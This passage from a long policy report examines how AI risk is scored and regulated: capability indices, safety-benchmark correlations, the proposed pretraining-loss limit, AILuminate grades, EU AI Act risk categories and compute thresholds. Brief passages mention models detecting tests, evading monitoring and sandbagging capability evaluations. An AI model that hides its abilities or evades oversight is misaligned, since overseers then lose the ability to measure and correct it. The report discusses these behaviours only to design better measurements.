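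Readers can't tell how far the reviewers differed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes no measure of their spread. The comments show at least one disagreement, in the governance domain, where some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

Even modest disagreement among reviewers would make several letter grades uncertain. If five reviewers grade each domain and their grades have a standard deviation of half a point, the standard error of a domain score is about 0.22. The standard error of the overall score is about 0.09 if errors in the six domains are unrelated, and closer to 0.22 if the same reviewers are strict in every domain. Either is larger than the margins by which Anthropic missed a B− (0.04), OpenAI a C+ (0.02) and xAI a pass (0.05).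 The companies' ranking is probably more stable than their letter grades, at least where the gaps between companies are large, because a strict reviewer lowers every company's score.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. The results table shows OpenAI falling from a C+ to a C since the previous edition, but that edition had two fewer indicators and a slightly different panel. A score 0.02 higher would have kept OpenAI at a C+.

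More reviewers would not correct for missing evidence. The index relies mostly on public information, and the institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and four of the nine did not. A low grade may therefore reflect secrecy as well as danger. Publishing the domain scores, the spread of the reviewers' grades and the amount of evidence for each company would help readers separate the two.

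## Benchmark data on how many dimensions are needed

The AI Safety Index averages six domains into one score, which loses little information if companies that do well in one domain do well in all of them. Researchers can check the same assumption for AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. If models' scores on dozens of benchmarks are strongly correlated, one number can summarize them all, and a regulator could set tiers along a single scale. Otherwise, two models with the same number may pose quite different risks.

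### How many benchmarks become one scale

A plain average of benchmark scores would be misleading, because most models have scores on only some benchmarks and some benchmarks are much easier than others. Testing specialists face the same problem when students sit different exams, and they solve it with item response theory, which estimates the students' abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark.

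Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
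|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points of ability to raise its score from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI, where scores rise quickly with ability, mainly separates models near its difficulty, because the rest score close to 0 or 100 percent.

An invented example shows how the method compares models that never took the same benchmark. Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. Model A has an ability of 130 and scores 50 percent on benchmark X, so X has a difficulty of 130. Model B scores 73 percent on X, and solving the formula for ability gives 130 + ln(0.73/0.27)/0.1, or 140. B also scores 27 percent on a harder benchmark, Y, so Y has a difficulty of 150. Model C takes only Y and scores 50 percent, which gives it an ability of 150. C is therefore 20 points above A,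 and the formula predicts that C would score 88 percent on X. Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so a computer looks for the values that fit all of them best.

The data determine only the relative sizes of the gaps between models. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave every prediction the same, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 143 is not 10 percent more capable than one at 130, because the zero point is arbitrary.

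Every other model has a 90 percent interval for its position relative to those two. In the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, OpenAI's o3 has a score of 146.8 and an interval from 143.9 to 148.9. If a tier began at 145, the index could not show with confidence which side of the line o3 belonged on. Older models often have much wider intervals, such as 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5.

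### One general factor or several

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the single number can't fully capture what models can do, but it still works fairly well. The formula accounted for an average of 71 percent of the variation in models' results on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40.

They also checked the scale against time horizon, which was not used to build it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. They used about 60 percent of the models to relate ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested the relationship on the others, where it accounted for 85 percent of the variation. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62 percent. A few did better than the combined scale, but each had at most 13 data points, so the close fit could easily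 be luck.

However, the formula's errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that mix text and images. That difference could matter more than the overall score when assessing hacking risk.

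A strong general factor also comes partly from comparing models of very different ability. Language models have improved at nearly everything since 2022, so any two skills will be correlated across a sample that runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, even if the skills have little to do with each other. Suppose a model's score for each skill is its general ability plus a part specific to that skill, and the specific parts have a standard deviation of 3 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 10 across all models, two skills will have a correlation of 0.92. If general ability has a standard deviation of only 2 among leading models, as it might, the correlation there falls to 0.31. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of one another on their original scale, or roughly four months of progress at the frontier. Regulators and companies mostly have to make decisions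 about models in this narrow range, where a single score is least informative.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tested whether more dimensions help. It gave each model four ability scores instead of one and allowed the weights on those scores to differ between benchmarks. It also added groups of people to the data, from average humans to committees of experts. Most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can put the two benchmarks in the right order of difficulty for both.

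The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- fluid intelligence, mostly abstract puzzles;
- scientific knowledge and reasoning;
- agentic capabilities, for long tasks such as software projects;
- legacy question answering, from older tests that are now too easy.

When the researchers left scores out and predicted them from the rest, the version with four abilities did far better than the version with one. This is good evidence that one dimension is too few, at least for a sample that includes people, but weaker evidence that four is the right number. Only 6 percent of the table had scores, and repeated runs of the program produced different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything and that new models in a family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten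 runs placed the human groups and some older models differently.

The fourth ability looks like an artifact of when the benchmarks were used. The eight benchmarks that define it most purely were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so nobody knows how current models would score on them. A statistical program will report a dimension wherever scores vary together, even if the cause is that evaluators stopped using a set of tests at the same time. The clustering studies of personality had a similar problem with skewed data.

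The four-ability model adds the weighted abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another, which isn't true of many dangerous projects. Suppose an attack requires both planning and coding, and an AI system has a 90 percent chance of success at one and 10 percent at the other. Its chance of completing the attack is 9 percent. A system with 50 percent at both has the same average but a 25 percent chance. An attempt to fit a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once did not produce a stable solution. An evaluator who reports the skills separately can combine them in whichever way the threat requires.

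### Whether safety rises with capability

If safety rose and fell with capability, a single capability index could measure both. *Safetywashing* (2024) correlated scores on safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores were highly correlated with capability and with training compute. A developer could use such a benchmark to present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. *Safetywashing* proposed that safety research focus on goals that researchers can separate empirically from general capability.

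Scores on a test of good conduct can correlate highly with capability because the test partly measures comprehension. A model that has to pick the more ethical of two actions in a story must first understand the story, and more capable models understand more stories. Its score may be weak evidence of what it would do if someone asked for help with the worse action. But a property can matter even if it correlates with capability. If larger models made fewer dangerous medical errors, patients would benefit whatever the reason.

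Dangerous knowledge also tends to rise with capability, and here a higher score means more risk. The WMDP benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In the analysis with four abilities, its chemistry and biology questions fell on the same dimension as GPQA and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The best model scored 81 percent on the chemistry questions, compared with 43 percent for human experts. For this hazard, a general measure of scientific skill may be a reasonable proxy and a separate dimension would add little, although a model's knowledge doesn't determine whether it will share that knowledge with a stranger.

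Strong models can differ widely in what they do when they don't know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives models a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience and allows them to decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. The firm published the results in October and November 2026.

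| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | | 4% |

If each of these models answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would give 236 wrong answers and decline 164 times, while Gemini 4 Argon would give 16 wrong answers and decline 384 times. A count of correct answers would not show that difference, which would matter to a doctor or an engineer who relied on the answers.

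The models did not all run at the same effort setting, which could account for part of the gap. The rates also cover different questions, because the questions that a more knowledgeable model fails to answer correctly are harder. Four models are far too few to establish whether guessing rises or falls with ability, but they do show that a model among the strongest in the world can have a high or a low rate. Developers can presumably influence the rate through training, for example by penalising wrong answers more heavily than refusals to answer.

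### A limit on pretraining loss

In November and December 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about whether a single continuous measure, pretraining loss, could serve as a limit on AI development. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln(*p*), and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

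Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this number should become a shared measure for AI developers. In his view, the many methods that turn a model into a product mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, learning to predict or compress text. He also thinks surprising new abilities emerge mainly through progress at compression. Unlike training compute, the usual proxy in law, loss reflects better training methods as well as larger computers.

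Pachocki also published measurements that companies normally keep secret. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), they cover 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

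Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects the main ways of auditing models to get worse and models to notice more often that they are being tested. He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

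The exact position of such a limit would matter less when the figure is falling quickly. At the pace of early 2026 and before, a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken about 11 months. At the more recent pace it takes less than seven weeks. An error in placing the limit would therefore change the date a developer reaches it by much less now, but the developer would also have much less time to react as it approaches the limit.

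*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki himself named. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they are not tied to evaluations that people can act on, they miss progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

Models' losses are hard to compare partly because they are measured per token. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 100-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 18. If one splits the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 30, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60. Only the second is below a limit of 0.70, though both have a loss of 0.18 per character. OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy, and Larsen and colleagues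 think a third party could readily build a shared set of test data.

Progress after pretraining is harder to measure with loss. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems and write code, but loss is measured before this stage. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observed that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

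Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first was that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which he demonstrated with OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The last column adds Epoch AI's public scores and their 90 percent intervals.

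| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal score | Epoch AI's public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128 to 130 (three versions) |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |

If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is 12 points more capable on Anthropic's scale. Measurement error can't explain why o3 ranks higher, because Epoch AI's intervals for the two models don't overlap. The gap is also large in practice, since the index formula, applied to Epoch AI's public scores, predicts ARC-AGI scores of about 15 percent for GPT-4.5 and 57 percent for o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses, but their capability scores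 are 130, 133 and 140.

Loss can therefore be a very reliable measurement without being a valid measure of capability. If a scale doesn't measure the intended property, using the whole scale instead of dividing it into tiers doesn't help.

Faisal quotes Kaplan's more exact conclusion that loss tends to give a "lower bound" on capabilities but no upper bound. A model with a very low loss is probably quite capable, so a loss below a set limit could sensibly trigger closer inspection, but a loss above it does not show that the model is safe.

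The second drawback is that companies could evade the limit. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan thinks that changes to training could worsen a model's loss while barely reducing its abilities. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produced the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite, because −ln(0) is infinite. More subtly, if one token in 1,000 contained the letter, and the model gave each of these a probability of one in ten trillion, its average loss would rise by about 0.03, which is more than the difference between GPT-4.5 and o3. Auditors who could inspect the training data and methods would probably catch this trick. But Larsen and colleagues doubt that auditors could always say what counts as cheating, since a company might have honest reasons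 for changing how it divides text into tokens or what it trains a model to predict.

Kaplan's third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is the most serious of the three objections, because steering developers towards a riskier method could leave people worse off than having no limit at all, whereas other rules can cover any progress the limit misses.

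These arguments count against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed "perplexity and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues share most of Kaplan's concerns and also worry that companies would accumulate better training methods during a pause and then advance very quickly once it ended. They still think the limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party administered it, because it would slow development and create a standard that people could improve.

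Kaplan would also track a model's general capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests that outside auditors work inside the companies to verify the figures. Together these measures form a profile, which would have separated o3 from GPT-4o. But a capability score exists only once a company has trained and tested the model, whereas the company can measure loss during pretraining and stop early. A model that sandbagged would also lower its capability score, so the score is reliable only if the measure of evasion is good enough to catch sandbagging.

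### Five grades from a violation rate

Some evaluators instead turn a continuous measurement into grades. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable response to prompts in 12 hazard categories. The categories include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, privacy, and weapons that kill indiscriminately. Other AI models judge the responses, and the share judged unacceptable determines the grade. Four of the five grades depend on a comparison with a reference system that MLCommons builds from openly available models.

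| Grade | Share of responses that violate the standard |
|---|---|
| Excellent | less than 0.1% |
| Very good | less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference share |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Poor | more than 3 times |

The grades are easy to understand, and the relative scale gives buyers a realistic comparison. But one system graded "good" can have up to three times as many violations as another with the same grade. A chatbot could also fall from "good" to "fair" without any change in its behaviour if MLCommons replaced the reference with a safer system.

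The top grade depends on very few responses. In a test with 12,000 prompts, 0.1 percent is 12 violations. A system with a true violation rate of 0.12 percent would average about 14, but in a little over a fifth of such tests it would get 11 or fewer by chance and receive an "excellent".

A system can also get a good overall grade despite a high violation rate in one category. Suppose the reference system has a violation rate of 2.5 percent in every category, and two chatbots each answer 1,000 prompts per category. The first has 10 violations in each of the 12 categories, while the second has 120 in the category for indiscriminate weapons and none in the others. Both have an overall violation rate of 1 percent and a grade of "very good", but the second chatbot's 12 percent rate for indiscriminate weapons would be graded "poor" on its own. MLCommons reduces this problem by also publishing a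 grade for each hazard.

A profile of the underlying rates, with their standard errors, would show how close each grade was to the next. It could also include the share of harmless requests that a system refuses, which a violation rate misses. A chatbot that refused every request would have no violations and be graded "excellent" despite being useless. Reporting its refusals of harmless requests would distinguish this chatbot from one that is both safe and helpful.

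## The EU AI Act's use-based risk categories in practice

The EU AI Act mostly classifies uses, so a developer can often work out a system's category before anyone has tested it. By contrast, a chatbot can get an AILuminate grade only after testing.

### How the Act classifies a system

Article 5 bans certain practices. One is "social scoring", which means rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them unfairly as a result. Another is inferring people's emotions from their faces, voices or movements at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

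Article 6 makes an AI system high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale, as some medical devices do. The second is when its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must then manage the system's risks, check its training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible.

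A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk category if it only does one of four things:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level;
- improving finished human work, such as the wording of a text;
- detecting departures from past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing the original judgement unless a person properly reviews it;
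- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or performance at work. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a tool that looks for hiring decisions that depart from company policy. It could qualify, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

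Article 6 describes the exemption as covering systems without a significant risk of harm. The Commission reads it as requiring no separate assessment of that risk. A system that meets one of the four conditions can be exempt even if some risk remains, and a listed system that meets none of them is high-risk even if it is harmless.

Article 50 adds transparency duties that depend on what a system does, whatever its risk category. Providers must let people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and must mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text.

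### Why the four-level pyramid misleads

The Commission explains the Act with a pyramid of four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), argues that this picture distorts the law. The pyramid labels systems with transparency duties "limited risk", but those duties apply alongside the duties at other levels. An avatar that interviews job applicants and scores their answers would belong on two levels at once, because its provider must meet the high-risk requirements and also make sure that applicants know they are talking to a machine.

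The pyramid also has no place for exempt systems. Their providers avoid the high-risk requirements but must still document why the system is exempt and register it in an EU database. Gil Gasiola treats these systems as a separate "non-high risk" level and would replace the pyramid with a diagram of yes-or-no questions. In Mökander and colleagues' terms, the Act looks like a Ladder but works more like a set of Switches, several of which can be on at once.

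A company that uses the pyramid as a guide may find that its system is high-risk, stop there and miss the duty to inform users. The levels are mostly lists of practices and uses, but the picture could suggest that someone measured the risk of AI systems and divided the scale into four. The pyramid remains popular. Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), from the European Parliament's research service, includes a version of it.

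### What applies in December 2026

No company has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The digital omnibus postponed them by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by a year for products.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
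| New bans on sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk requirements for products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. According to Marcelin, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

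Guidance on the categories is late too. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission released only a draft, on 19 May. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the Commission's help desk for the Act still presents the text as a draft. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

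The omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component", which had caused much of the doubt in appliedAI's classification of business systems. Software that only improves performance, convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that schedules repairs to save money is therefore probably not a safety component, but it probably is one if mechanics rely on it to warn them that a crane's brakes are wearing out. Many cases in between will depend on how directly a missed warning could lead to an accident.

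### A tool that ranks job applicants

A tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant's fit with a job and gives the recruiter a ranked list is one of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and none of the four exemptions fits. The tool also profiles people, because it evaluates them from their personal data, so it could not be exempt even if one did fit. The table changes one feature of this tool at a time.

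| Change to the tool | Category | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter reviews every ranking and can overrule it | Still high-risk | Lower, if the review is careful |
| The developer halves the number of wrongful rejections | Still high-risk | Lower |
| The employer has 200,000 applicants instead of 20 | Still high-risk | Many more people affected |
| The developer splits the tool into three linked programs | Still high-risk | None |
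| An avatar asks the applicants questions | Still high-risk, with a duty to disclose that it is AI | Probably small |
| It converts CV files and sorts degrees into standard classes, without scores | Exempt, but registered | Much lower |
| It compares companies' bids for a contract instead of people | Outside this high-risk use | Lower for individuals |
| It infers applicants' emotions from their faces | Banned | Higher |

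Human review doesn't change the risk category of a tool that ranks job applicants, because the tool's purpose stays the same. The Act treats human oversight as one of the requirements for high-risk systems. This seems sensible, since a recruiter with 500 applications may never look below the top 20. But it also means that the tool's category doesn't reflect how many of the CVs recruiters read.

The label also doesn't depend on how many people the tool screens or how accurate it is. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 2 percent of applicants. An employer with 20 applicants would usually wrongly reject nobody, while one with 200,000 would wrongly reject about 4,000 suitable people. Halving the error rate would spare about 2,000 of them, but the tool's category would stay the same.

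Removing the scores from a hiring tool changes both its category and its risk. The Commission distinguishes between describing an application and evaluating it, so a tool that displays an applicant's job history unaltered may fall outside the high-risk category. But a tool without scores can still be high-risk if it applies labels such as "high fit" and "low fit", or produces a skills profile that determines who reaches the shortlist.

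The ban on emotion recognition covers inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions or typing rhythm, and the Commission's earlier guidelines on banned practices extend it to recruitment. The Commission does not count the content of typed text as biometric data. A tool that infers nervousness from how an applicant types would therefore be illegal, while one that infers it from what the applicant writes would only be high-risk. Being rejected for seeming nervous might affect an applicant in much the same way in either case. The distinction reflects intrusiveness more than the harm of a wrong decision, since people can choose their words more easily than they can control their faces or typing rhythm.

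### Objections to fixed categories

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) favours stricter rules for riskier AI but argues that important parts of the Act don't follow this principle. He says lawmakers fixed the categories in advance, with limited evidence and without weighing risks against benefits, which causes overregulation in some areas and underregulation in others. Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, had support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, but describes the work as independent.

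The EU AI Act's fixed fields of use can put systems that pose similar risks in different categories. In one of the European Commission's examples, an accounting firm uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The system is not in the high-risk law enforcement category because the firm acts on its own behalf. A similar system that profiled suspects for the police would be in that category, although a false alarm at the accounting firm could also have serious consequences for a client.

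The best argument for fixed categories is that companies know their duties before they invest in a product. That is true for an ordinary applicant-ranking tool, which is plainly on the list, but less so for borderline products, as appliedAI's many unclear cases suggest. The draft guidelines have 451 numbered paragraphs, and a small company may need a lawyer to find the relevant ones.

Fixed categories also make inspections easier. An inspector can often tell from a tool's instructions and advertising that it ranks applicants. Measuring how often it wrongly rejects them would require knowing how well the rejected applicants would have done in the job, which is usually unknown. The exemption is harder to check than the category, because it depends partly on how much the output influences recruiters.

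Ebers's point about benefits is stronger. If recruiters wrongly reject 5 percent of applicants without the tool and the tool wrongly rejects 2 percent, an employer with 200,000 applicants would make 6,000 fewer mistakes by using it. The Act's risk categories don't account for this benefit. However, the employer can still use a high-risk tool if it meets the requirements. The tool could also be more accurate overall and still discriminate, for example if most of the remaining mistakes affected disabled applicants, which is a reason to check its data and results.

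A use-based law can take safeguards into account, as the new bans on sexual images do. Under the digital omnibus, a company may not offer an image generator that can easily produce such images, even if it was never meant to, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A company can therefore take its generator out of the banned category by adding effective filters, whereas testing a ranking tool for bias does not take it out of the high-risk category. Giving credit for safeguards rewards improvement, but it requires regulators to decide how much protection is enough.

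The evidence for the high-risk list can improve over time. The Commission must review the list every year, and it can add or remove uses under set conditions without a full new law. To add an exemption, it needs "concrete and reliable evidence" that some systems on the list pose no significant risk. If Ebers is right about the original list, this is a higher standard of evidence than the EU met when it wrote the rules. He thinks the problem can be fixed, and recommends that the Commission use its guidelines and its power to amend the Act to base the categories on evidence and on both risks and benefits.

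### Redesign and relabelling

Any boundary gives companies a reason to move their products across it, which sometimes benefits the public. A developer that removes scores from its hiring tool to qualify for the exemption also removes the main way the tool could harm applicants. But a developer might instead replace the scores with written summaries that influence recruiters just as much, and call the tool preparatory. Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify, although authorities can overrule them and fine a company that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

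The European Commission's draft guidelines try to prevent the most obvious ways of evading the high-risk category. If several programs jointly influence a hiring decision, the Commission treats them as one system, so a provider can't avoid the category by splitting a ranking tool into harmless-looking parts. A provider also can't rely on a disclaimer if its other material promotes the excluded use, for example if its terms of service forbid recruitment but its advertising shows a picture of a shortlist.

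General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify by use because they have so many uses. According to the European Commission, a chatbot presented as suitable for almost anything can count as high-risk unless its provider clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses, which gives providers a strong incentive to do so. If an employer then adapts the chatbot to rank job applicants anyway, the employer may take on a provider's duties. Under the omnibus, the original provider doesn't have to hand over its technical documentation if it had clearly excluded high-risk uses. The duties would then fall on a business that knows much less about how the chatbot works.

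The timetable also gives companies a reason to launch early. High-risk systems already on the market before the new rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the digital omnibus clarifies that selling one unit before then also exempts later units of the same model. A company that first sells its ranking tool on 1 December 2027 could keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launches an identical tool two days later would have to meet them all. The first company would also have a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that made the tool fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

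### South Korea's "high-impact" AI

Ebers argues that other countries should not copy the Act, but some have made similar distinctions. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" AI. The fields it lists include hiring and loan decisions, so the applicant-ranking tool would probably count as high-impact too.

Under the Korean definition, a system is high-impact only if it is in a listed field and can significantly affect or endanger people's lives, safety or basic rights. In the EU, a listed system is high-risk unless it fits a narrow exemption. A Korean company therefore has more room to argue that its system has too little effect to qualify, which partly answers Ebers's objection but makes the outcome less predictable. The Korean law reduces this uncertainty by letting a company ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system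 is high-impact.

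## Compute and revenue cut-points in law

A list of uses is a poor way to classify a model that can do almost anything, so the EU AI Act has a separate category for the most capable general-purpose models, which it identifies mainly by training compute. California and New York use compute together with the developer's revenue. These thresholds are easier to apply than the definition of a high-risk use, but in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models fall below California's compute threshold, including some that advanced the frontier.

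### How three laws classify models and developers

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

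The Act allows for the presumption being wrong in either direction. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. An annex lists what it should consider, including the model's size, data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a large effect on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

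California's SB 53 has no such exceptions. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by moving computation to later stages. According to the National Law Review, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it begins to train such a model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

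As first passed by the legislature, New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs. Amendments in 2026 replaced the cost test with California's revenue threshold. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three states' laws.

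| Law | Compute line | Revenue line | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| SB 53, all frontier developers | 10²⁶ | None | Publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | 10²⁶ | $500 million | Also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks |
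| RAISE Act, large frontier developers | 10²⁶ | $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

SB 53 sets few requirements for how safe a model must be. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers only have to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU requires more of developers, even though its compute threshold is ten times lower.

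The laws also count computation differently. The EU Act's explanatory text includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, while SB 53's definition doesn't mention it. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and 4 × 10²⁵ to generate practice problems for it with an older model. The total exceeds 10²⁶ only if both count.

### Why legislators chose compute

A developer can calculate compute before training begins, which is earlier than it can measure loss or capability. For most language models, pretraining takes roughly

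6 × active parameters × training tokens

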